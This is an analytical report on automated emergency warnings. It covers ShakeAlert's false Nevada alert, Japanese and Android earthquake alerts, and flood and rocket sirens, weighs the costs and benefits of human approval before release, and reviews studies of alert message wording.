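At 8:07 on a Thursday morning, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles from the supposed epicenter, received an alert telling people to drop, cover and hold on. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports that at least one television station, KTVU, covered the quake as news.

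Seismologists were on duty at the time, as they are around the clock, but they don't review alerts before phones receive them. ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that they checked the data after the alert went out, found that it was false and removed the event from the agency's web pages. According to USGS's *Post ShakeAlert Message Summaries*, a person reviews each message for an earthquake of magnitude 4.0 or more before it goes on the agency's earthquake website.

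The USGS announced its mistake on X, and the Berkeley seismology team behind MyShake posted its own notice at 9:55, almost two hours after the alert. People near the supposed epicenter could tell within a minute that something was wrong, because no shaking came. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), a report that the system generated five minutes after the alert, lists the predicted arrival of the S-waves as about seven seconds after the message in Carson City, 12 in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. Human approval could have prevented the false alarm, but if an official took 15 seconds to check each alert, shaking from a real earthquake in the same place would have reached all three cities by the time the warning went out.

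The USGS explained what caused the false alert on January 13, 2026, in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*. Five seismometers near the California-Nevada border had sent bad readings. Three did so because communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centers were malfunctioning. A fourth was faulty. The fifth was in a town and picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter. The software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case."

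Scientists had already given part of this account to the New York Times. Rowe said a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a role. Angie Lux, who works on ShakeAlert at Berkeley, said the station had caused data transmission problems and that the alert system should have thrown out the bad data (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

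The rule that at least four stations must agree is meant to stop one broken sensor from setting off an alarm. It works well if stations fail for separate reasons. If each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad reading at any given moment, the chance that four particular stations all go wrong at once is one in a trillion. But if three of them depend on a data link that itself fails one time in a thousand, a false alarm needs only that link and the fourth station to fail, and the chance rises to one in a million. On December 4, the communications fault produced three of the four readings the rule required, and the broken seismometer and the urban noise produced two more.

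The five-second pause didn't help either. The estimate stayed at magnitude 5.9, and phones well outside the 100-kilometer limit received the alert, so the pause presumably ended without lowering the estimate. Waiting corrects an estimate when good data are still arriving, but here the only data still arriving came from the same faulty sources. A better safeguard would be to check whether nearby stations that should have detected the earthquake had recorded nothing, or to count stations that share a communications link as one.

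Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert, and Lux told the Times much the same. Her paper lists one earlier event, among the 95, with no real earthquake behind it. That is consistent with their statements if the event never reached phones, which is possible because only 41 of the system's detections in that period became public alerts. MyShake reported more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

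Within a week, five members of Congress wrote to the director of the USGS (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking when there was none, what safeguards the agency has for unusual readings and whether it would add more, how it was working with state and local emergency managers to assess the effects, and what criteria it uses to issue alerts. They did not ask for a person to approve alerts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the false alarm to the Trump administration's cuts at federal agencies. The Interior Department, which oversees the USGS, called the cause "purely technical" and Newsom's remarks irresponsible. None of the causes that the USGS later published is clearly related to staffing, although a shortage of maintenance staff could explain a failed power supply or data link.

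The January explanation answers the first question fairly well but the second only in part. The USGS said it was changing how the software recognizes false triggers, but not what the changes were or when they would be ready. It had disconnected some Nevada stations in the meantime. It does not appear to have announced a completed fix since. In September 2026 Carson Now reported that the Nevada laboratory would receive $300,000 to plan an extension of ShakeAlert to the state. More stations there would give the software more readings to compare, provided they don't all send their data through the same link.

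The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* lists the episode as a failure of an AI system, though the term fits only loosely. The steps that McGuire and colleagues describe are mostly seismological formulas with limits that engineers chose, which is why the USGS could trace the error to five stations within six weeks. Investigators would probably find it harder to explain a false alarm from a detector trained on data.

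### Japan's national system

The Japan Meteorological Agency has sent earthquake warnings to the public since 2007. They go out automatically over television, radio and phones when the software predicts strong shaking. Japan has far more large earthquakes than the American west coast, so its system has been tested more severely.

Japan's automated earthquake warning system had its hardest test in the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011. The public warning went out less than ten seconds after the first station detected the earthquake, and people in the northeast received it before the strongest shaking. But the software greatly underestimated the magnitude, and the warning left out the Tokyo area, where the shaking was also strong. In the following weeks, aftershocks in different places often happened at nearly the same time, and the software sometimes treated them as one large earthquake.

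Three later errors show how hard it is to decide which readings belong together. In August 2013 the agency warned much of western and central Japan of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake near Nara, and high-speed trains stopped. The earthquake was actually magnitude 2.3, but noise from a seabed sensor had inflated the estimate. In January 2018 two small earthquakes happened almost simultaneously, one near the Pacific coast and one on the other side of the country, and the software treated them as a single larger one. In July 2020 an earthquake struck near the remote island of Torishima, hundreds of kilometers south of Tokyo. The software placed it much closer to the capital and overestimated its magnitude, so people across eastern Japan received warnings but felt no shaking.

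Unlike the Nevada case, each of these began with a real earthquake, however small. The agency apologized and revised its methods but kept automatic release. ShakeAlert's engineers faced the same problem. Their software used to match detections by distance and time, which sometimes split one earthquake into two, so they changed it to compare which stations had recorded the shaking.

### Android phones as seismometers

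Google's system needs no seismic stations. It uses the accelerometer in Android phones, the sensor that detects when a phone is turned sideways. If a phone is lying still and its accelerometer picks up something like a P-wave, the phone sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers. Timmer (2025) explains in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* that the servers look for many phones shaking in the same area, then check whether the pattern matches the way seismic waves spread, so a truck that shakes one phone as it passes doesn't trigger a warning.

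The system then sends one of two alerts. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action" is for stronger shaking, and it fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

Android alerts have spread much faster than government systems. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that about 250 million people had access to earthquake early warning in 2019 and 2.5 billion had it by 2025, mostly because of Google. Google launched its alerts in New Zealand and Greece in 2021. In October 2026 it expanded them from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 and said it had delivered over a billion alerts (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*). In countries without a national system, an Android alert may be the only warning. Venezuela had no national system when two earthquakes struck in June 2026 (Boone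 and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*). Mousavi points to videos in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* by Google's researchers, reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. By the end of March 2024 it had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and Timmer reports that only three were false. In two of these, thunder shook phones over a wide area. In the third, an unrelated alert made many phones vibrate at once. As in Nevada, many sensors agreed because something other than an earthquake had affected them all. In response, Google improved how its software recognizes sound waves.

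The false alarm rate of about one in 400 events is very good, but it covers a period that ended before the best-known mistake. In the early hours of February 14, 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Brazil's seismic network had recorded nothing, although its instruments can detect earthquakes below magnitude 2. The network's coordinator, Sergio Fontes, suggested that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Google said that it had detected unusual phone signals near the coast, apologized and temporarily switched off the alerts in Brazil, as PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country* reports. While the alerts were off, Brazilians would have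 had no Android warning of a real earthquake.

Google's worst failure was missing the severity of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck southeastern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023. Its software estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. That earthquake and a second one later in the day killed more than 55,000 people. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people could have received a Take Action alert for the first earthquake, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but the system sent only 469 of these alerts. Half a million people received a quieter alert, which doesn't override Do Not Disturb and was unlikely to wake anyone. For the second earthquake, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million of the quieter kind.

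Human approval could not have prevented this. An approver can hold back a warning that the software generates, but in Türkiye the software didn't generate a strong enough one, and nobody could have worked out the true magnitude by hand in time. This detection failure did far more harm than all of the system's known false alarms combined.

Google changed the software and ran the first earthquake through it again, and this time it produced ten million Take Action alerts. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the next earthquake, because engineers had changed the software with this one in mind. A fairer test came in April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users with 99 percent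 precision, meaning that very few alerts went to people who did not need one. The median warning time for weak shaking was 56 seconds, but people close to the epicenter had much less. This was still a moderate earthquake, and most of the researchers who assessed the system work for Google.

Google's disclosure of the problem in Türkiye is also a concern. It first told the BBC that the system had "performed well," and more than two years passed before its researchers published what had gone wrong. The USGS published the causes of the Nevada false alarm after 40 days, while members of Congress were asking questions. Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems, but Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked whether some countries would decide they don't need their own because Google already has one. A government that did so would depend on a system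 whose thresholds it had not set and whose errors it might not hear about.

### Flood sirens, rocket alerts and river forecasts

Some towns have sirens that a river gauge can set off. In Comfort, Texas, just downstream of Kerr County, a siren sounds when a creek reaches a set level, and firefighters can also sound it by hand. It works even when every official is asleep, but residents have to know beforehand what the siren means and where to go. Such sirens also won't sound automatically if the flood has swept the gauge away or comes down a stream without one.

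In Israel's rocket alert system, radar tracks a launch, software calculates where the rocket is likely to land, and sirens and phones sound in the areas at risk. Soldiers supervise the system, but people near the Gaza border have only about 15 seconds to reach shelter, so nobody can deliberate over each launch. In March 2018 the system misclassified machine-gun fire from Gaza as rockets. Sirens sounded, and Israel's Iron Dome air defense system fired interceptors at targets that didn't exist. Such an error can be acceptable in a warning but not in a decision to fire, because the sirens sent people to shelters for a few minutes, while the interceptors were expensive and could have dropped debris on a town.

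Google publishes its flood forecasts on a map and sends alerts to phones in many countries. River forecasts can come days ahead, so the reason to automate them is coverage rather than speed. Google covers far more rivers than its staff or local officials could review, and in many of those places no agency makes a comparable forecast. It's also harder to tell when a flood forecast was wrong. If the river rises but stops short of a village, the people there may have had a false alarm or a narrow escape, and without a gauge there may be no record of which.

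### How far the earthquake record applies to other hazards

Earthquake alerts are well suited to automation because the system detects a single hazard that engineers understand well and can test against past events. The USGS runs new ShakeAlert software on recorded earthquakes from the US west coast and Japan, and on simulated ones. One score measures how many places with strong shaking would have had at least ten seconds of warning. Another falls when alerts go to places that barely shook, so software that warned everyone would not do well on both. An AI system that warned of any hazard would need a comparable test for each type. Thousands of recorded earthquakes are available for testing, but there are far fewer dam failures or toxic gas leaks, and each one is different.

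The wording of an earthquake alert is also fixed. On December 4 the software was wrong about the earthquake, but it sent the standard instruction, which people had written long before. ShakeAlert and Android don't write their own instructions, so their records provide no evidence about the errors a language model could make in the text of a warning.

An error rate that is acceptable for alerts telling people to take cover could be far too high for alerts telling them to evacuate. A person who gets under a desk for no reason loses a minute, and in Google's survey of its users, 79 percent of those who got an alert but felt no shaking still called it very helpful. People who like the alerts may be more likely to answer such a survey, but a similar figure seems unlikely among people who drove out of town with their children at 3:00 a.m. because of a fire that never existed. Evacuation can cause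 crashes and block roads that fire crews need, and moving hospital patients can kill them.

Finally, people soon discover whether an earthquake alert was right. Within a minute of the Nevada alert, people near the supposed epicenter could tell that no shaking had come, and seismologists had data from other stations confirming it. This limits the harm from a false alarm and gives engineers a clear error to fix. Residents can't check a warning about an odorless gas themselves, so they could stay indoors for hours before anyone established that the air was safe.

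Other hazards have some of these features. A tornado alert could use fixed wording and ask people to do something easy, such as move to an interior room, and forecasters would usually know within an hour whether it had been right. A flood siren that tells people to walk uphill is similar. The earthquake record gives reasonable support for trying automatic release of such warnings, if the detector has been tested on the hazard in question. It gives much less support for an automatic evacuation order, even one with fixed wording, and almost none for an AI system that chooses the hazard, the protective action and the words by itself.

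## When a false alarm costs more than a delay

Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how often real dangers and false alarms occur and how much harm each does. The calculation starts from a rule meteorologists have used for decades.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protective action costs C whether or not the danger arrives, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the danger has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, and acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when

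p > C ÷ L

An authority should warn when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. Anders Ångström described forecast users by this ratio in papers from 1919 and 1922, according to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule gives the best results over a long run of decisions. Researchers now use the rule to judge AI forecasts. *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers extreme rain up to six hours ahead, both calculate how much a forecast would save users with different cost-loss ratios.

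*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Running up the hill costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is $60 to $600, or 0.1, so the boy should have cried wolf whenever he thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of one. As many as 90 percent of his cries could have been false without leaving the villagers worse off, but they stopped listening after two or three.

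People's ratios differ, and NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains that each user does best with a threshold equal to their own ratio. A hospital that would have to move patients has a much higher ratio than a family that can walk upstairs, but a phone alert reaches both at the same moment. Alerts could instead give the probability and let people decide. *Lives Saved vs Time Lost* (2023) estimates that tornado warnings of this kind would reduce both deaths and the cost of time spent sheltering.

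### How low a threshold can go

It can be best to send an earthquake alert even when the chance of damaging shaking is far below 50 percent. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that had every earthquake's magnitude and location the moment it began. Even that system couldn't predict the shaking at a given building exactly, because actual shaking often differs from the best estimate by a factor of two. They simulated ten million earthquakes in California for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20 percent of gravity, and varied how likely damage had to be before the system sent an alert.

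| Probability of damage needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes that brought an alert | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

The 50 percent threshold misses so many because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Only a tiny fraction of the small ones shake the building unexpectedly hard, but that fraction still outnumbers the large earthquakes that set off an alert.

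If damage would cost a user 100 times as much as taking cover, alerts at a 5 percent probability would save 80 percent of the cost of damage, though 79 percent of the alerts would be false. Waiting for a 50 percent probability would save only 28 percent. The higher threshold is better for a factory whose shutdown costs half as much as the damage it prevents. With that ratio, the formula that Minson and colleagues use shows that alerts at a 10 percent probability would raise the factory's costs by 49 percent compared with having no warnings, while alerts at 50 percent would cut them by 8 percent. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so the researchers doubt that early warning is a good tool for nuclear plants.

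Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that users willing to act at a lower threshold of expected shaking also get longer warnings on average, because the system doesn't have to wait for the earthquake to grow.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

To apply the cost-loss rule, an authority needs to know how likely an alarm is to be true. That probability is often low for rare dangers, even when the detector is excellent.

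Take a flood detector that checks a creek once a minute and wrongly reports a flood once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector produces about 0.53 false alarms a year, or roughly one every two years. If a real flood comes once in ten years and the detector always catches it, there are 0.1 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that are true is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.53) = 0.16

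so 84 percent of the alarms are false. With one such detector in each of 3,000 counties, a country would have about 1,600 false alarms a year, or more than four a day. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could make only one error in about five million checks.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines the problem in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from attacks. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000 would still be wrong in about a third of its alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98 percent of its alarms would be false, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to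 respond by then.

Robert Matthews of Aston University uses the same reasoning to explain why scientists are unlikely to predict earthquakes reliably before they begin. Devastating earthquakes are so rare that any warning sign would need a very low false positive rate before officials could trust it enough to evacuate a city.

Under the cost-loss rule, an alarm with a 16 percent chance of being true is worth sending if the expense and harm of acting on it are less than 16 percent of the loss that acting would prevent. Walking uphill easily meets that test, but moving a hospital might not. The base-rate calculation is therefore a strong argument against automating protective actions only when those actions are expensive or harmful.

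It also shows that reviewing every alarm doesn't have to be much work. A national desk covering all 3,000 counties would see about five alarms a day, though roughly five in six would be false.

### When approval pays

Approval prevents harm by stopping false alarms, and causes harm by delaying true warnings or stopping them by mistake. It pays when

F × q × C > N × L × [s(t) − (1 − v) × s(t + d)]

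The left side is the yearly saving. F is the number of false alarms a year, q is the share that the reviewer stops, and C is the cost of each false alarm.

The right side is the yearly loss from requiring approval. N is the number of real events a year, and L is the loss in each that people could avoid with ample warning. A warning released at time t averts a share s(t) of that loss. If approval adds a delay of d, the warning averts only s(t + d). The reviewer wrongly stops a share v of the true warnings, so 1 − v of them go out. Even instant approval increases losses if the reviewer stops any true warnings, because the bracket equals v × s(t) when d = 0.

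The effect of a delay depends on how s falls over time. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) defines the "expected cost of delayed action" as the value of taking the best action now minus that of taking the best action later. Horvitz and Seiver applied the idea to transporting injured patients and to NASA software that helped ground controllers respond to faults in the Space Shuttle's engines. In some emergencies the loss grows steadily with delay. In others, such as when a creek is about to cover the only road out of a valley, the loss is negligible until a deadline passes and then very large, and often nobody knows exactly when the deadline is. Horvitz and Seiver also account for the chance that whoever acts later will choose the wrong action, as v does here.

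### An earthquake, a flash flood and a river flood

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the condition works. The dollar figures cover deaths and injuries as well as property and lost time. The earthquake alert tells people to take cover, the flash flood warning tells residents of a few streets to move uphill, and the river flood warning orders a town to evacuate.

| | Earthquake | Flash flood | River flood |
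|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year (F) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Share the reviewer stops (q) | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Cost of each false alarm (C) | $1 million | $0.3 million | $5 million |
| **Saved by approval each year** | **$0.45 million** | **$0.63 million** | **$1.2 million** |
| Real events a year (N) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Avoidable loss in each (L) | $200 million | $20 million | $100 million |
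| Notice without approval | 20 seconds | 60 minutes | 24 hours |
| Delay from approval (d) | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Share of loss averted without delay, s(t) | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Share averted after the delay, s(t + d) | 5% | 68% | 89.5% |
| True warnings wrongly stopped (v) | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| **Lost through approval each year** | **$7.0 million** | **$0.40 million** | **$0.14 million** |

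For the earthquake, approval loses about 16 times as much as it saves. The 20 seconds of notice is realistic for a large earthquake. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated warnings for the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and found that strongly shaken areas could have had up to 20 to 30 seconds. Even on the generous assumption that a reviewer could stop 90 percent of false alarms in 15 seconds, each false alarm would have to cost almost $16 million before approval saved more than it lost.

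Requiring approval for the flash flood warning saves modestly more than it loses, provided that somebody always answers within five minutes. If nobody answers for 90 minutes on one night in 20, by which time the flood has arrived, the yearly loss rises to $0.73 million. The saving barely changes, at $0.64 million, so approval then loses more than it saves. A timeout that sent the warning automatically after ten minutes without an answer would fix this, averting 66 percent of the loss. Approval would then save about $0.60 million a year and lose $0.40 million.

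For the river flood, approval saves more than eight times what it loses. A one-hour delay makes little difference with 24 hours' notice, and most of the loss comes from the 1 percent of true warnings that the reviewer wrongly stops. That share would have to reach about 13 percent before approval lost as much as it saved. With a day's notice, a colleague might still spot the mistake and send the warning.

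### Reviewing only the doubtful alerts

An authority doesn't have to treat every alert from a system the same way. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an email assistant that estimates how likely a user is to want an appointment added to a calendar. Depending on that probability and the consequences of a mistake, the assistant does nothing, asks the user or goes ahead.

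A warning system could work similarly. For a single alert with probability p of being true, approval pays when

(1 − p) × q × C > p × L × [s(t) − (1 − v) × s(t + d)]

With the invented flash flood numbers and a reviewer who always answers, the system should immediately send any alert that is more than about 21 percent likely to be true. It should refer alerts between about 1 and 21 percent to a person. Alerts below that range aren't worth sending even after review. For the river flood, a person should review anything less than about 74 percent likely.

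For the earthquake, the cutoff is only 1.3 percent. Alerts much less likely than that to be correct aren't worth sending, so a person would have almost nothing to review.

Such a scheme depends on accurate probabilities from the machine. *MW-Nowcast* calculates them by producing several forecasts of the same storm and finding the share in which rainfall passes a set level. If the forecasts all share an error, they can agree and still be wrong, and an overconfident system would then send its worst mistakes without review.

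### Reviewers who see the same faulty data

The condition overstates the benefit of approval when the reviewer and the system rely on the same source. Suppose half of the flash flood system's false alarms come from a faulty gauge feed, and the official on duty checks that same feed. The official stops none of those alarms and 70 percent of the rest, so q falls from 70 to 35 percent. Approval then saves about $0.32 million a year, less than the $0.40 million it loses, even if the official always answers within five minutes.

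The official could phone someone near the creek, but that takes time. If the call extended approval to 15 minutes and cut the share of loss averted to 64 percent, the yearly loss would be $0.79 million, more than approval would save even if the call restored q to 70 percent. Connecting a second gauge or a camera to the system beforehand would provide the same check without the wait.

Shared faults also undermine the base-rate calculation. The average of 1,600 false alarms a year suggests a steady four or five a day, but if all 3,000 counties run the same software, one bad update could cause hundreds in a single night. Even an error rate measured over several years might not reflect such a night. This is a good reason to let a national desk halt all automatic warnings when an implausible number appear at once, even if nobody reviews them individually.

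The condition leaves out floods that the machine misses, because human approval can't correct those, just as it couldn't have corrected Google's underestimate in Türkiye.

### Harm from the false alarm itself

Counting only lost time underestimates C, the average cost of a false alarm. Paté-Cornell points out in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that a false alarm about a major terrorist attack could endanger people by causing a mass evacuation. Suppose that one false flash flood warning in 50 leads to a fatal fall or car crash, and that the authority values preventing a death at $10 million. That adds $0.2 million to C, raising it from $0.3 million to $0.5 million. Human approval would then save about $1.1 million a year, enough to justify requiring it even if nobody answered on one night in 20 and there was no timeout.

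Authorities can also reduce the cost of false alarms by warning fewer people. In October 2007, the NWS stopped issuing tornado warnings for whole counties and began issuing them for smaller areas around the storms. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that this might save 66 million hours of sheltering a year, worth $750 million. The estimate already allows for the many people who ignore warnings. If smaller warning areas halved the cost of each false alarm in the flash flood example, human approval would save only $0.32 million a year and would no longer be worth its cost.

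### Lost belief in later warnings

A false alarm may also make people less likely to act on the next warning. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found more tornado deaths and injuries in places with higher false alarm ratios. In the flash flood example, suppose each false alarm reduces the benefit of the following year's warnings by 2 percent. Those warnings avert an average of $7 million in losses a year, so the reduction costs $140,000. Adding that to the original $0.3 million would also make approval without a timeout worthwhile.

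Missed events can damage trust too, as Paté-Cornell notes, so an authority can lose some credibility when human approval makes its warnings late. The earlier *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) sets out a method for weighing false alarms against lead time that accounts for people's memory of past alerts.

An authority could instead protect trust by requiring the machine to be more certain before it issues a warning. Roulston and Smith tested this in a simple model where the share of people who comply equals the forecast probability required for a warning, so a 30 percent threshold gets 30 percent compliance. If every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58 percent, even when taking precautions costs almost nothing. That is close to the 60 percent threshold the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

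But the benefit shrinks for rare events. When high-probability forecasts were rare and people had little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5 percent. Roulston and Smith also assumed how false alarms affect compliance, which they say researchers understand poorly, so their 58 percent is an illustration, not a recommended setting.

### Averages and disasters

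The cost-loss rule minimizes average costs over many decisions. Carter notes that a business with little capital might protect itself more often than the rule requires, because it couldn't survive a run of losses. Similarly, a town can absorb several needless trips uphill, but one late warning of a rare, deadly flood could kill hundreds of people. Officials can reasonably give extra weight to that outcome, which strengthens the case for releasing flash flood warnings automatically where people can easily reach high ground.

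Officials have to decide how much extra weight to give it, and how much weight to give a death or a night's lost sleep. These are value judgments, and officials have to make them whether or not a person approves each warning.

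## How the length and content of a phone alert affect what people do

How much of a loss a warning prevents depends on when it goes out and on what people do after their phones sound. If the message leaves them unsure, they look for confirmation, which can use up the minutes that automatic release would save.

### From reading a warning to acting on it

Most research on phone alerts relies on the warning response model, which Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen set out in 1990. In this model, people usually start out assuming they are safe. Before they act on a warning, they have to understand it, believe it, see that it concerns them (which researchers call personalizing the risk) and decide what to do. At any point they may look outside, phone a neighbor or turn on the television to find out more, which is called milling.

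People may understand and believe an alert about a flood "in your area" but assume it refers only to the houses beside the creek. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, surveyed residents after a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado. More than a quarter of those who had received a phone alert did not think it applied to them.

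Under the model, a complete message should tell people five things they would otherwise have to look into: who is warning them, what is coming, whether it will reach them, when it will arrive, and what they should do.

Suppose automatic release saves the five minutes an official would take to approve a warning, but the automated message is vague and people spend eight minutes longer confirming it. They leave three minutes later than they would have with a clear message that an official had approved. If the automated message is as clear as the official's, they leave five minutes earlier. The trade-off hardly arises for earthquakes, because people have no time to confirm the warning before acting.

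Milling is also how the public catches false alarms. A message that gets people moving without checking increases both the benefit of a true warning and the harm of a false one, because more people will act on it. The detector's accuracy therefore matters more when the wording is better.

### What longer messages change

In 2013 Bean and colleagues ran seven online experiments for the US Department of Homeland Security with 2,012 volunteers, most of them in California. One experiment compared a standard 90-character alert with improved messages of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters. The longest was about the length of a broadcast alert. Participants imagined receiving the message on their phones, then rated how well they understood it and how likely they would be to look for more information before acting. The table shows the share who scored above a midpoint on each scale.

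| Message | Understood it, believed it and could decide | Saw that it concerned them | Likely to mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Improved, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Improved, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Improved, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message did better than the standard alert on all three measures. After adjustment for differences between participants, its standardized effects were 0.39 on interpretation, 0.23 on personalizing and −0.33 on milling (seeking more information before acting). Lengthening the message from 90 to 140 characters did not reduce milling. The experiment tested no messages between 140 and 1,380 characters, a range that includes today's limit of 360.

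Emergency managers in a focus group agreed that only the 1,380-character alert had enough information for people to protect themselves. They still preferred 140 characters because they thought the public wouldn't read more. One admitted that even an emergency manager who received a short alert would probably look for more information before taking shelter.

*Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) also found that longer messages made people less inclined to seek confirmation. In *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2016), participants who read short alerts and tweets about a nuclear detonation often called them confusing, hard to believe and impersonal. The same six researchers wrote all three works, so agreement among their findings is weaker support than a replication by another group would be.

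A later experiment found no reduction in milling. Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, randomly assigned 401 people, nearly all Californians, to one of four warnings about a tsunami from a distant earthquake. The first was a real NWS warning from 2011, and the second was a clearer rewrite that named cities and explained what to do. The third shortened the warning to 140 characters, and the fourth split the rewrite into a sequence of 11 short messages.

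Average understanding was 4.27 out of 6 for the short message and 4.95 for the rewrite. People also found the rewrite more helpful for deciding what to do, rating it 5.06, compared with 4.41 for the short message. These effects are modest, since the choice of message explained about 5 percent of the variation in understanding and 3 percent of the variation in helpfulness ratings. The 11-part sequence did about as well as the single long message, but participants saw every part in the right order, and a phone network might drop parts or deliver them out of order.

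The four groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to act before confirming the warning. People who read the rewrite thought they should start moving after an average of 126 minutes, compared with 174 minutes for those who read the short message, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

The type of hazard may explain part of the disagreement. In another of the 2014 experiments, 67 percent of people who read a 90-character alert about radiation scored high on milling, compared with 53 percent for an active shooter and 52 percent for a tsunami. When the alerts were 1,380 characters long, the three figures were within four percentage points. Most people have some idea what to do about a tsunami, so extra text may add little. Radiation is unfamiliar, so a short alert leaves people with more to find out.

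### Complete messages at phone length

The most relevant test for today's phones, reported in *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025), compared three types of message, all short enough to send as real alerts. The messages covered blackouts, police incidents, infectious disease, heavy snow and chemical releases. Some participants read an ordinary message that lacked some of the five elements, others read an ordinary message that had all five, and others read a standardized message built from vetted phrases. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) gives the sample as 973 New Yorkers, or roughly 325 for each type of message.

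People understood and believed the standardized messages more than the ordinary ones, and were more confident that they could protect themselves. Standardizing the messages made no difference to whether people thought the warning applied to them, to deciding what to do, or to their intention to look for more information. Sutton reports that standardized messages also outperformed ordinary ones in a repeat of the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities.

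The evidence that wording reduces milling, the delay while people seek confirmation before acting, comes mainly from messages almost four times as long as the limit for a phone alert. Within that limit, a complete message seems to help people understand and believe a warning, but it can't be relied on to make them act minutes sooner.

In the 2025 experiment's police example, the incomplete message told people to stay inside and lock their doors, while the other two told them to avoid a street. Some of the difference in ratings could come from those instructions. Sutton helped develop the standardized phrases and now advises governments on using them through a consulting service, The Warn Room, so a test by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

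Casteel and Downing (2016), in *Assessing Risk Following a Wireless Emergency Alert*, tested the effect of adding graphics to an alert, not the effect of its length, although their subtitle asks whether 90 characters are enough. Participants imagined driving through an unfamiliar part of the country when a tornado warning arrived. Some saw only text, and others saw the text with an outline of the warning area, a radar image or both. The graphics did not change how participants judged the risk or how long they took to judge it. Bean and colleagues had found that a map helped if it marked the reader's own position but made the results worse if it did not. A map may be useful only if people can see whether they are in the danger area.

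### Which elements matter most

Bean and colleagues also removed one element at a time from the message. Leaving out the guidance had the largest effect. The share of people who scored high on understanding what to do fell from 52 to 17 percent, and the share likely to mill rose from 46 to 66 percent. Without the description of the hazard, the share who scored high on understanding the risk fell from 55 to 33 percent, and the share who saw that it concerned them fell from 50 to 33 percent.

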